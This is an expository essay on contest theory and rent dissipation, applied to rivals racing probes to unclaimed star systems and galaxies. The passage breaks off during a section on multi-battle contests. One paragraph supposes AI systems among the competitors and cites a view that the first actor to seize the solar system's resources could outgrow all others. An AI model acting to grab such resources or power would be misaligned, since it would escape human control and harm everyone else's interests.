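# Contest theory and the waste of cosmic resources in competition

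## What rivals waste when they compete for a prize

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources to win something, where the losers do not get their spending back. Examples include lawsuits, lobbying, patent races and wars. The theory also applies to a case that nobody has faced yet, in which two rivals send craft to the same unowned star system and each spends fuel, material and industrial capacity to secure its claim. One rival eventually gets the system, but the spending does not increase the star's output, and neither rival recovers what it spent. Their combined net gain is the system's value minus what both of them spent.

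In contest theory, the *prize* (many papers say *rent*) is the valuable thing that rivals compete for but do not create by competing. *Effort* is whatever a rival uses up to increase its chance of winning the prize or its share of it, measured in the same units as the prize. The *dissipation rate* is the rivals' total effort divided by the value of the prize. At a rate of one, which economists call *full dissipation*, the rivals together use up on average as much as the prize is worth, so as a group they gain nothing on average.

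Contest theory predicts how much rivals will spend by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no rival could do better by changing only its own. Suppose two rivals compete for a star system worth 100 units, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. For simplicity, each can spend only 10, 25 or 40. If both spend 10, each has an even chance of winning and expects to come out 40 ahead. But either could then raise its spending to 25, win five times in seven, and expect to gain about 46. If both spend 25, each expects to gain 25. A rival that dropped back to 10 would expect about 19, and one that went up to 40 would expect about 22, so both stay at 25. Total effort is 50 and the dissipation rate is one half, although both rivals would be better off spending 10 each, and better off still spending nothing and tossing a coin for the star system.

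The dissipation rate does not depend on how much the rivals had at the start. The *share of everything lost* accounts for this by dividing total effort by the rivals' starting resources plus the prize. If each rival in the example began with 1,000 units, they have used up 50 out of 2,100, or about 2.4 percent. If each began with only 25, the contest and its dissipation rate are the same, but the rivals have used up 50 out of 150, or a third, and the loser has nothing left.

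The share of everything lost can never be higher than the dissipation rate, because it divides the same effort by a larger total, and it can be far lower. If the rivals can use only the resources they held at the start, full dissipation destroys at most half of everything, since they must have begun with at least as much as the prize is worth. They could lose nearly everything only if they kept putting their winnings back into the contest. Competition that destroys the whole value of the prize therefore does not necessarily destroy nearly everything there is.

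### Where the idea came from

The idea that competing for a prize itself wastes resources grew out of surprisingly small estimates of the harm that monopoly does. Economists started to measure this harm in the 1950s, and two studies of the United States put the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product, according to the figures that Tullock (2003) reprints in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*. These studies counted only the deadweight loss, which comes from the sales that a high price prevents. The remaining customers also pay the monopolist more, but textbooks treated this extra money as a transfer that left society as a whole no poorer.

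In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Gordon Tullock disputed the claim that transfers waste nothing. The article opens with the economist Robert Mundell's warning that unless someone re-examined the tools behind the tiny estimates of welfare losses, people would conclude that economics had ceased to be important. If a firm would earn $100 as a monopolist and can get rid of its competitors by spending $99, it will spend the money. Its books will then show a profit of $1, and a statistician reading them will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters. Similarly, a stolen radio still plays, so society hasn't lost the radio, but the thief's time and the owner's locks were used only to determine who has it.

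Three journals rejected the article, two because they thought it was wrong and one because it thought the point was already well known. A new and obscure journal then published it. A few years later, in *The Cost of Transfers*, Tullock (1971) extended the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. He argued that wherever a transfer is likely, people will invest in getting it or stopping it.

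The name "rent-seeking" comes from Anne Krueger, who reached much the same theory without citing Tullock. Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, looked at import licences in poor countries, which let their holders buy at the low world price and sell at the high domestic one. How people competed depended on how the government handed out the licences. Where firms got them in proportion to their capacity, owners built plant they knew would stand idle. Where wholesalers got them in proportion to the number of applications, too many small wholesalers set up. Where officials decided case by case, applicants travelled to the capital, hired the officials' relatives, or paid bribes. Krueger put the rents at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968.

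Those percentages measure the prizes, not the effort spent competing for them. Krueger acknowledges that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to observe how competitive rent-seeking is, and argues that with prizes so large it would be surprising if nobody competed for them. That is reasonable, but it does not establish that people spent anything close to the prizes' full value.

The clearest argument that rivals spend the full value of a prize competing for it comes from Richard Posner, a law professor at Chicago, whose article on the subject appeared in 1975. The working-paper version, *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974), assumes that firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit is zero, and that the cost of seeking it does not rise as more firms join. Together these assumptions make total spending equal to the value of the monopoly. If ten firms have equal chances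 at a monopoly worth $1 million, and all are indifferent to risk, each spends $100,000. The winner gains $900,000, but the ten firms together have spent $1 million. The cost is hard to see because most of it falls on the losers, in failed lobbying campaigns and unsuccessful applications for charters.

Posner's estimate of the cost of monopoly depends heavily on the zero-profit assumption. When he applies his formulas to data from one of the old studies, the cost rises from 0.1 percent of national product to about 3.4 percent, entirely because he counts the rent as lost. He distrusts that study's data, so the proportional increase is more instructive than the final figure. He defends the assumption on the grounds that economists standardly make it, that almost anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence, and that he knows of no better evidence, but he offers no measurement of what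 applicants actually spend.

### Spending that only looks like waste

Some of what a rival pays out, such as a bribe, is a transfer rather than effort in the sense above, because the official gains what the briber gives up. Krueger and Posner both warn that bribery can still lead to waste, because a job that attracts bribes is itself a prize. People will take extra degrees to qualify for it and go without work while they wait for an opening, and that time is lost. Competition for the job may therefore use up much of the bribe's value. Similarly, if one rival in space pays another to leave a star system alone, the payment wastes nothing unless it leads third parties to build fleets in order to be worth paying off.

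An honest auction reduces waste because the winner's money goes to the seller instead of being used up in the competition. In Posner's day, the American regulator gave television licences to whichever applicant made the best case at a formal hearing, and the applicants' spending on hearings produced nothing else. Selling the licences to the highest bidder would have turned that cost into a payment to the public, provided that penalties kept bidders from spending just as much on rigging the sale. Some allocation rules discourage effort in uglier ways. In Posner's example, a trade union admits only the sons of members, or only whites, so outsiders have nothing to gain by spending money to get in.

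Some spending that helps win the prize is also useful in itself. When American regulators held air fares above cost, airlines that could not compete on price competed on service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers got some value from the extra service, but less than it cost, or the airlines would have offered it without the high fares. Only part of the money was therefore wasted. The race for patents may do better still, because it draws resources into invention, which an ordinary market could well neglect. Rivals racing to a star would presumably use up fuel but also develop better engines that stay useful afterward.

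A rival's private cost can also be larger than the social cost. If many rivals want the same few specialists, the specialists' fees go up. Each rival pays more, but the increase is income to the specialists. Society loses only the work they would otherwise have done, so adding up the rivals' bills can overstate the damage. Posner mentions in a footnote that this gap between private and social cost would arise if his assumption of constant costs failed.

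Defence is harder to classify. An essay from the Independent Institute objects to treating money spent on locks as waste, arguing that any sensible system of property includes some prudent self-protection and that locks are cheaper than police at every door. That is right if the alternative is a world with thieves and no locks. But the dissipation rate uses a world in which nobody steals as its baseline, so it counts locks as effort, even when buying them is an owner's wisest choice.

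### The cosmic prize

The European Space Agency's *How many stars are there in the Universe?* gives about 100 billion stars for the Milky Way, with a range up to ten times that. Not all other galaxies are within reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent now will never catch up with anything beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this distance at 16.5 billion light-years. Within it are some 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, and the boundary could be quite different if the expansion does not keep accelerating. Craft slower than light would also reach less, and at a tenth of the speed of light they could get to only a thousandth as much matter.

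The usual proposal for reaching other galaxies is the *probe*, an uncrewed craft that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself from local material, and sends the copies on. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within range. Their plan is to dismantle Mercury and surround the Sun with solar collectors, which takes about 31 years in their model because the early collectors power the digging for the later ones. Launchers then send the probes directly to their targets. At 99 percent of the speed of light, about 4 billion galaxies are in range. This is fewer than Ord's 20 billion partly because of the speed and partly because the count covers only bright galaxies. Even the design that uses the most energy needs only about six hours of the Sun's output for the whole launch. Each arriving probe would then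 build and launch copies within its new galaxy, and two or three generations of copies would be enough to claim nearly every star.

These calculations concern what physics allows, and nobody has a blueprint. The six-hour figure is for a probe whose self-copying part weighs 30 grams. At 500 tons, the calculation's cautious upper limit, the same launch could need more than 11,000 years of sunlight. That is still little energy on a cosmic scale, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) treats the basic feasibility as settled by this earlier work. This work separates the resources needed to settle the universe from those needed to settle it ahead of somebody else. A lone settler would use a trivial part of what it gained. It would also have little reason to hurry, because Ord finds that a year's delay puts only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or three galaxies,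 out of range. That fraction is so small that waiting a million years to build slightly better ships would be worth it. The main reason to hurry, or to send far more than the job needs, would be that someone else might get there first.

Nobody owns cosmic resources, and the rules for acquiring them are unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming celestial bodies as territory, but Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay on influencing the long-run future, notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view. The United Nations committee on outer space is still discussing the matter. Its meeting on 24 September 2026 was the first of six planned, according to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026). Those talks concern nearby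 resources, and no diplomats are discussing other galaxies.

Advanced AI changes who might compete. Probes need to work for very long periods without a crew, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that AI and full automation will arrive within the next few millennia. With these technologies, neither a government nor a company would need a large skilled population to build an industry in space. The competitor could be any AI-empowered actor, meaning a state, company, group or AI system that relies on advanced AI for most of its planning, research and industry. Forethought adds that the first such actor to seize the solar system's resources could have a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and might outgrow everyone else without using force. In that case, nobody would be left to contest the galaxies, and the wasteful rivalry would be the earlier one over who gets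 that lead.

If several such actors did survive to look outward, it is unclear whether they would use up the whole value of the prize in competing for it. Unlike Posner's ten firms, they would probably be few, with little prospect of newcomers, and the prize would be vastly larger than everything they owned, so their starting wealth might limit their spending. But the economist Robin Hanson has modelled settlers who burn resources as they race outward, and starting wealth does not limit that kind of spending.

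## Contests in which more effort buys a better chance

Posner's ten firms spend the whole value of their monopoly because he assumes that competition leaves no profit. In 1980 Tullock replaced this assumption with a game in which each rival chooses the most profitable amount to spend, given what the others spend. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) restates the game as two people bidding for a political favour. The politician may have other reasons to prefer one of them, or may judge the bids badly, so the higher bidder has the better chance but can still lose. When there are few rivals and luck matters a lot, together they spend well under the full value of the prize.

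### The model and its solution

Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and rival i spends effort xᵢ. Its chance of winning is

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Economists call a rule that turns efforts into chances a *contest success function*, and a contest with this rule is a *Tullock contest*. The power r is the contest's *decisiveness*. If one of two rivals spends twice as much as the other, its chance of winning is 59 percent at r = 0.5, 67 percent at r = 1 and 80 percent at r = 2. At r = 0, spending makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the contest turns into an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest spender always wins and the losers still pay.

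To find out how much each rival spends, take one that spends x, and let S stand for everyone else's efforts, each raised to the power r and then added up. This rival expects to gain

V · xʳ / (xʳ + S) − x

It should go on adding effort as long as one more unit raises its expected winnings by more than one unit, and stop where the two are equal. Calculus turns that into the condition

V · r · xʳ⁻¹ · S / (xʳ + S)² = 1

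If the rivals are all alike and spend the same amount, then S is (n − 1)xʳ, and xʳ + S is n·xʳ. Most of the powers of x cancel, which leaves V · r · (n − 1) / (n²x) = 1. Each rival therefore spends

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

and all n of them together spend r(n − 1)V/n. Dividing by V gives a dissipation rate of r(n − 1)/n. For two rivals, r = 1 and a star system worth 100, each spends 25, which is where the two rivals who could choose only 10, 25 or 40 also ended up.

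The value of the prize has dropped out of the rate. If the star system were worth a million times as much, the rivals would spend a million times as much on it and burn the same fraction. The number of rivals does matter. With ten of them and r = 1, each spends only 9 instead of 25, but the total climbs from 50 to 90, and each can expect to come out ahead by just 1. These are the dissipation rates when equal rivals all take part:

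| Number of rivals | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | no such equilibrium |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99% | no such equilibrium |

The last column has gaps because the calculus compares an amount of effort only with nearby amounts, and a rival can also make no effort. When r is 1 or less, the formula still gives the best choice, because each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. When r is above 1, the first units of effort achieve little and later ones achieve more, so a rival may do better with no effort than with the amount the formula gives. At that amount, each rival's expected gain is V(n − r(n − 1))/n², which is negative when r is above n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten.

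For two rivals with r = 3, the formula gives a dissipation rate of 150 percent. Tullock gave cases like this a lot of attention because they seemed to mean that rivals would spend more than the prize was worth. Baye and colleagues explain that the formula doesn't apply here, because both rivals would lose on average and either could do better by dropping out. They prove that in equilibrium two rivals together never spend more on average than the prize is worth, although they can spend its full value when r is 2 or more.

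In a larger field, some potential rivals may stay out. Kawamori (2020), in *Extractive Contest Design*, proves that the symmetric amounts are best replies for a series of powers that reach the limit of n/(n − 1), and then considers what happens when more rivals are available than the contest can support. With ten possible rivals and r = 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which three of them each spend a third of the prize's value, using up all of it, and the other seven spend nothing. In another, only two take part, and together they spend 75 percent of the value. The technology and the prize are the same in both, so a prediction of the waste must also account for how many rivals take part.

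### A chance of everything or a share for certain

Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the fractions in these formulas can be either each side's chance of getting the whole prize or the share of the prize that each side gets for certain. The algebra is the same in both cases if the rivals care only about their average winnings.

The first reading, a chance of winning the whole prize, usually fits a single star system. Two rivals could divide a system's asteroids, but if the first to set up an industry there can shut the other out, one gets everything and the other gets nothing. Across a region with many systems, luck tends to average out. Suppose 10,000 equally valuable systems each go to one of two evenly matched rivals, independently of the others. Each rival will almost certainly win between 49 and 51 percent of them, so it can treat about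 half the region as guaranteed.

That holds only if luck is independent from system to system. If one side's probes all share a hidden design flaw, that side could lose every system at once, so a single chance outcome again decides the whole region. This matters a great deal to a cautious rival. An actor that needs a few thousand galaxies and has little use for more would much prefer a certain tenth of the reachable universe to a one-in-ten chance of all of it. The simple formula leaves out such preferences because it treats the two as equally good.

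### What makes rivals burn less

Inequality between the rivals helps. Suppose r = 1 and two rivals value the prize at V₁ and V₂. The same stopping condition now gives V₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² for one and V₂x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² for the other. Each spends in proportion to what the prize is worth to it, and total effort is

V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)

If two rivals value the prize at 100 and 50, they spend 33.3 in total. The rival who values it more spends 22.2 and wins two times in three, and the other spends 11.1. Two rivals who both valued the prize at 100 would spend 50 in total. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*, their survey of these models, that a rival with less at stake makes less effort, which lets its opponent make less effort too. If the values are 100 and 1, total spending is less than 1.

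Total effort understates the waste, however, because the prize sometimes goes to the rival who values it less. With values of 100 and 50, this happens one time in three, so the prize is worth 83.3 to the winner on average. A peaceful handover to the rival who values it more would have produced 100. The contest therefore loses 16.7 through misallocation, in addition to the 33.3 wasted in effort.

A gap in ability reduces waste much as a gap in desire does, so the most wasteful contests are between closely matched rivals. If both rivals value the prize at 100, but each unit one spends counts for as much as ten units from the other, then by the same algebra each spends about 8.3. Their total is 16.5, compared with 50 if they were evenly matched, and the abler rival wins ten times in eleven. An actor with a long lead in AI and industry might therefore take a star system while spending little,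 even if a weaker actor wanted it just as badly.

Rising costs also hold spending down. So far each unit of effort has cost the same, but a rival that launches more probes may have to move on from its best sites to worse ones. Suppose that the chance of winning equals a rival's share of all the probes, and that the cost of launching x of them is x raised to a power γ. When γ is 2, twice as many probes cost four times as much. Now describe the same contest by what each rival pays instead of by how many probes it launches. Its chance depends on its payment raised to the power 1/γ, so this is an ordinary Tullock contest with r = 1/γ, and the dissipation rate is

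(1/γ) · (n − 1)/n

*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) restates this result. With quadratic costs, two rivals waste 25 percent of the prize's value and ten waste 45 percent, as in the r = 0.5 column of the table. The share never exceeds half, however many rivals compete.

The cap of one half depends on the first sliver of effort costing almost nothing, as it does when costs are purely quadratic. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, find that if the return on the first unit of spending is bounded, total spending in very large contests approaches the full value of the prize, even when the rivals differ. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and x units of effort cost x + x²/10, so that even the first unit costs something. Two rivals then spend 34 percent of the prize's value in total, ten spend 68 percent and a hundred spend 92 percent. As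 the number of rivals grows, each makes less effort, and at low effort each extra unit costs about as much as the first. Real probes must have some minimum cost, so rising costs limit the waste mainly when there are only a few rivals, which is the more likely case for distant galaxies.

Making effort use more resources doesn't reduce waste in the *signalling* tournaments that Frankel and Kartik mainly study. In these, contestants know their own ability but not each other's, and the prize goes to whoever seems ablest, so everyone spends resources on displays to stand apart from those just below. If displays take more resources, contestants make smaller ones, but each still spends the same fraction of its expected winnings, because a display works only if a slightly weaker contestant would lose by copying it. Under the simplest assumptions, that fraction is (n − 1)/n, the Tullock rate for r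 = 1. If rivals in space settled their claims by displaying their strength, making the displays harder to produce would therefore save no resources.

### Where decisiveness comes from

Jia and colleagues treat r as a measure of noise. The higher r is, the more the outcome depends on effort rather than luck. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021), which studies people who run contests to get work out of others, similarly treats r as a measure of how well the organiser can see each contestant's effort. It doesn't measure how fierce the rivals are, because their motives don't affect it. Nobody organises a contest for a galaxy, so there r would depend on engines, distances, weapons and accidents.

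The rivals' motives affect V, which is strictly the difference in value to a rival between having the prize itself and seeing the other side have it. Suppose a star system is worth 100 to each of two actors, but each thinks it would be 80 percent as good for the other to have it. V is then 20, and with r = 1 they spend 10 between them, a tenth of what the system is worth. Two actors who each saw the other's ownership as worthless would spend 50. If equal rivals both became ten times greedier, they would value the prize ten times as highly and spend ten times as much on it, so the fraction of its value that they spent would stay the same.

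Some technologies give r = 1 exactly. If a claim goes to whichever probe arrives first, and every probe has an equal chance of being first regardless of who sent it, then a rival that sends 30 of the 40 probes has a 75 percent chance of winning the claim. The same is true of research in a model that Jia and colleagues describe, where firms pay for separate trials of new designs. Each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the trials.

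Decisiveness falls below 1 if the attempts aren't independent. A second probe of the same design, launched along the same path, may well be lost to whatever destroyed the first, so it adds less than the first did. Decisiveness would also be lower for long journeys through poorly mapped space if unforeseen delays affected the outcome more than any effort a rival could make. Extra energy may also help little, because near the speed of light even a large amount adds only slightly to a craft's speed.

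If engineers could calculate arrival times to the day, however, and the first arrival could keep everyone else out forever, a slightly faster rival would always win, and the contest would come close to an all-pay auction. Fighting on arrival might also reliably favor the stronger side. Hirshleifer cites the old saying that God is on the side of the larger battalions, and in Lanchester's classic equations of combat, the stronger force is certain to win.

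The outcome also depends on whether the winner of the most systems can then take the rest. Suppose a region has 1,001 star systems, and the stronger side has a 55 percent chance of winning each one. If each side keeps what it wins, the stronger side gets about 55 percent of the region. If the side with more systems can drive the other out, the stronger side gets everything about 99.9 percent of the time, again provided that luck in each system is independent. A small advantage in effort then almost always decides the whole region, even though the individual contests are as noisy as before.

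Nobody has data to estimate r for interstellar claims. Independent attempts by two equal rivals give a rate of one half, and a much higher rate requires more rivals or a contest in which small leads are decisive. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan depends on cheap, reliable probes, which could make small leads more decisive by reducing the role of luck.

### Ratios or differences

The Tullock rule is popular partly because it is easy to work with, but it also has a principled justification. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives it from general properties that a contest might have. The key one is *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, under which the odds between two rivals depend only on their own efforts. If the odds between A and B are two to one, they are still two to one after C joins. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same number also leaves their chances unchanged,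 the rule must take the ratio form, in which each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to their effort raised to a power.

Both conditions can fail in space. If C launches from A's side of the galaxy and aims for the same stars as A, it takes more from A than from B, which changes the odds between A and B. The scaling condition holds for separate probes racing to be first, where three against one has the same odds as three million against one million. It fails if a star system goes to the side that lands the larger force and dust destroys each craft at random. Luck can easily reverse a modest difference in numbers between small fleets, but the losses average out when the fleets are huge, so the larger one almost always wins.

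Hirshleifer's alternative is the *difference form*, in which only the gap between the efforts counts. One rival's chance, or its share, is

1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how sharply the gap counts. As Jia and colleagues explain, the choice between the two forms goes back to how luck works. The ratio form can arise when luck multiplies effort, as when a random fraction of a fleet survives. The difference form can arise when luck adds or subtracts an amount that has nothing to do with the size of the effort.

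The two forms differ most in whether they allow peace. In a Tullock contest, a rival that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any. Two rivals can therefore never both hold back in equilibrium, because either could take the whole prize with a token effort. In the difference form, a rival that makes no effort keeps some chance or share. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to both sides, the first unit of effort gains a rival at most one unit of value, so neither makes any effort and the dissipation rate is zero.

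One side may also give in. Hirshleifer works through a case with the same k in which the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize more spends 65.8 and has a 93.3 percent chance of winning, while the other spends nothing and still has a 6.7 percent chance. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, the first side would have spent almost the same amount, 64, but the other would have spent 16.

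Hirshleifer suggests the ratio form for clashes on an even battlefield with full information, and the difference form for clashes where the weaker side has places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted. The ratio form therefore fits an unclaimed star better, because an actor that sends no probe gets no part of it, and a single probe wins it if the rival sends none. The difference form seems to fit better once both sides hold territory, since a conqueror would have trouble finding and emptying every refuge in a galaxy.

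The difference form treats 1,000,010 probes against 1,000,000 exactly like ten probes against none, which is hard to believe of any real contest. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, construct a family of difference forms that can avoid this problem, so that multiplying all the efforts by the same number doesn't change anyone's chance of winning.

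Where luck comes in fixed amounts, the size of the prize also affects the fraction of it that is spent on competing. In Hirshleifer's example, peace between equals lasts only while the prize is worth at most 4/k, or 100. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, find a similar dependence with a huge number of entrants. In their model, an entrant's performance is its effort plus a random amount, and the best performers win equal prizes. Suppose that half the entrants win, luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost of effort is its square. Entrants then spend 8 percent of the total winnings on effort if the prize is 1, and 40 percent if it is 5. Each entrant's effort rises in proportion to the prize, so its cost rises with the square of the prize. In a Tullock contest with the same quadratic costs, effort rises only with the square root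 of the prize, so the fraction spent stays the same.

For prizes as large as galaxies, whether luck comes in fixed amounts or grows with the fleets could matter more than the exact value of r. If it comes in fixed amounts, an accident that could decide a contest for one asteroid would hardly affect a contest for a billion stars. Rivals that used up only a small fraction of the asteroid in fighting over it might then use up a much larger fraction of the stars. If luck grows with the fleets, they would use up the same fraction of both.

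## When the whole value of the prize is spent

Rivals can spend the whole value of a prize even without the open competition that Posner assumes, provided that luck plays no part in who wins, as in an all-pay auction. Hillman and Samet (1987) prove in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that evenly matched rivals in such an auction together spend the full value of the prize on average, even when there are only two of them. A contest among a handful of AI-empowered actors could therefore be as wasteful as one among thousands.

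### Why no fixed bid is stable

Suppose a star system is worth 100 to each of two rivals and goes to whichever commits more fuel and material. If both commit 40, each has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 10. Either could instead commit 41, win for certain and gain 59. At any equal commitment below 100, each rival would likewise do better by committing slightly more. If both commit 100, each expects to lose 50 and would do better to commit nothing. But if one commits nothing, the other should commit only a tiny amount, and then the first should outbid it. Whatever fixed amounts the two choose, at least one of them will want to change.

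The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, which means that each rival picks its bid at random, with fixed probabilities. Let F(x) be the probability that a rival bids x or less. An opponent that bids x then wins with probability F(x) and expects to gain

V · F(x) − x

A rival is willing to pick at random only if all the bids it might pick have the same expected gain, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. The range of bids starts at zero, and a bid of zero gains nothing. So every other bid must gain nothing on average either, which gives

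F(x) = x / V

Each rival's bids are therefore spread evenly between zero and V. The average bid is V/2, so the two rivals together spend V on average. Neither has to randomize deliberately, as long as neither can predict the other's bid.

With n rivals competing for a prize worth V, Hillman and Samet find that the probability of a rival bidding at most x, F(x), is (x/V) raised to the power 1/(n − 1). Each rival bids V/n on average, so the total still averages V. When ten rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each bids 10 on average, but half of its bids are below 0.2, so an observer would see a few huge efforts and many token ones. There are also equilibria in which some rivals stay out and the rest spend the same total on average.

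Hillman and Samet also consider a minimum bid, which in space might be the cost of the smallest probe that works. If the minimum is 20, each of two rivals stays at home a fifth of the time, so 4 percent of the time nobody goes and the prize is unclaimed. Average combined spending drops to 96, but average winnings drop to 96 too, so the rivals still spend all that they win. Rivals who dislike risk bid less, because they are certain to spend the bid but may not win the prize, and so they keep part of its value.

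### Spending more than the prize is worth

In an all-pay auction with full dissipation, the rivals' combined spending equals the value of the prize on average, but in a particular contest it can be much lower or higher. With a prize of 100, two rivals might by chance spend almost nothing, or almost 200. The winner bids 67 on average and the loser 33, so the average winner gains 33 and the average loser loses 33. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Baye, de Vries and Kovenock, 1997) calculates how often combined spending exceeds the value of the prize. With two rivals this happens exactly half the time, falling to about 44 percent as the number of rivals grows. Someone who studied only the contests with the highest spending would wrongly conclude that rivals habitually overspend.

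A rival never bids more than the prize is worth in an all-pay auction, but it may spend more than that in a *war of attrition*, where both sides keep spending until one gives up. Neither side can recover what it has already spent, so each weighs only the further spending needed to hold out a little longer against the chance that the other is about to quit. Hillman and Samet note that evenly matched rivals again together spend the prize's full value on average. In the standard solution for two rivals, there is about a 14 percent chance that both rivals each spend more than the prize is worth.

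Average spending cannot exceed the value of the prize as long as a rival can walk away without losing anything. It can if the loser must also give up something it already owns. Suppose an unclaimed system is worth 100, and the loser of the contest for it must also hand the winner territory worth 50. The difference between winning and losing is now 200, so two evenly matched rivals in an all-pay auction together spend 200 on average, twice what the unclaimed system is worth. Each ends up 50 worse off on average, the same amount it would lose by staying out. Hillman and Samet mention a model by Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz with a similar result, in which the contestants themselves supply the money that the winner receives.

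### When one rival is stronger

The full-loss result weakens when the prize is worth more to one rival than to the other. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) use this to explain why many lobbying contests have few participants and why those participants spend little compared with what politicians hand out.

Suppose the star system is worth 100 to one rival and 50 to the other. The weaker rival will never bid above 50, so the stronger one can be sure of winning for 50 and keeping the other 50. It won't accept less than that from any other bid. The weaker rival's bids must therefore leave it with exactly that much, which happens if the weaker rival stays out half the time and otherwise picks evenly between zero and 50. The stronger rival, for its part, picks evenly between zero and 50 every time, which leaves the weaker one with nothing on average. In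 general, with values V₁ and V₂, where V₁ is the larger, average total effort is

V₂/2 + V₂²/(2V₁)

and the stronger rival keeps V₁ − V₂. Here total effort is 25 + 12.5, or 37.5. Misallocation costs another 12.5 on average, because the weaker rival wins one time in four. The combined loss is 50, exactly what the prize is worth to the weaker side.

The following table compares these totals with those of a Tullock contest with r = 1.

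| Value to each rival | Total effort, Tullock contest (r = 1) | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 100 and 25 | 20 | 15.6 |
| 100 and 10 | 9.1 | 5.5 |

Removing luck from a contest thus raises spending when rivals value the prize similarly and lowers it when they value it very differently. Spending in the two columns is equal when the weaker rival values the prize at about 41 percent of the stronger rival's value. Below that point, the weaker rival tries in the Tullock contest mainly because it might win by luck, which it can't do in an all-pay auction.

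Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a gap in ability works like a gap in value in an all-pay auction too. If both rivals value the system at 100 but one must spend ten units to match each unit from the other, they spend 10 in total and the abler rival keeps 90. With a two-to-one gap they spend 50. With a gap of only 5 percent they spend about 95, so rivals don't have to be perfectly equal to spend nearly the whole value of the prize.

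Additional weak competitors don't raise total effort. If the third-strongest competitor is weaker than the second, it stays out, and so does everyone below it. If several competitors tie for second place, there are many equilibria, and total effort differs among them. With values of 100, 50 and 50, Baye and colleagues' formulas give a total of 37.5 if one of the weaker competitors stays out and 36.2 if both take part on equal terms, so the extra competitor slightly reduces total effort.

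### Full loss when luck still matters

Two rivals can waste the whole value of the prize even if the bigger spender sometimes loses. In a Tullock contest with r = 2, two equal rivals each spend half the prize's value. Baye and colleagues show that above r = 2 the equilibrium is in mixed strategies, as in the all-pay auction, and still uses up the full value if the rivals can choose to spend any amount.

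If rivals can spend only in large increments, they leave a little of the prize's value unspent. For example, with r = 3, a prize worth 3 and bids in whole units, each rival in equilibrium bids zero with probability 1/7 and bids 1 or 2 with probability 3/7 each. Together they spend an average of 86 percent of the prize's value. The unspent share approaches zero as the increments become small relative to the prize, and a single probe is very small relative to a galaxy.

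The other way to lose everything while luck still matters is free entry, where new rivals join until joining is no longer profitable. In a Tullock contest with r = 0.5, effort never uses up more than half the prize's value, but Cornes and Hartley (2002) point out in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that the cost of joining must be counted too. If the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 1, fifty rivals join. They spend 49 on effort and 50 on entry, which leaves only 1. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, almost nothing is left when the entry cost is small.

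A high entry cost has the opposite effect. If joining the same contest costs 40, a second entrant would expect to gain only 37.5 before paying the fee, so it stays out. The first entrant gets the prize unopposed, and the loss is 40 percent of the prize's value. Building an industry that can launch intergalactic probes might well be such an entry cost, but an actor that had already built one for other purposes would need very few extra resources to join another contest.

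For the whole prize to be spent, newcomers must also be as capable as those already competing. Suppose r = 1, the prize is worth 100, and one strong contestant faces an unlimited supply of weak ones who pay twice as much for each unit of effort. By Cornes and Hartley's method, weak contestants join until they make no profit, together spending 50 and winning half the time. The strong one spends 25 and wins the other half. Total spending is therefore 75 percent of the prize, and the strong contestant keeps the remaining 25 as profit because nobody equally capable can join.

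### Contests that take many battles

A war or a technological rivalry usually takes more than one round, and it isn't obvious whether more rounds mean more waste. They give rivals more occasions to spend, but an early defeat may persuade one side to stop trying. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study two rivals who fight a series of battles for a single prize at the end. The winner can be chosen by any rule based on the record of wins and losses. Luck matters a good deal within each battle, as in a Tullock contest with r of 1 or less.

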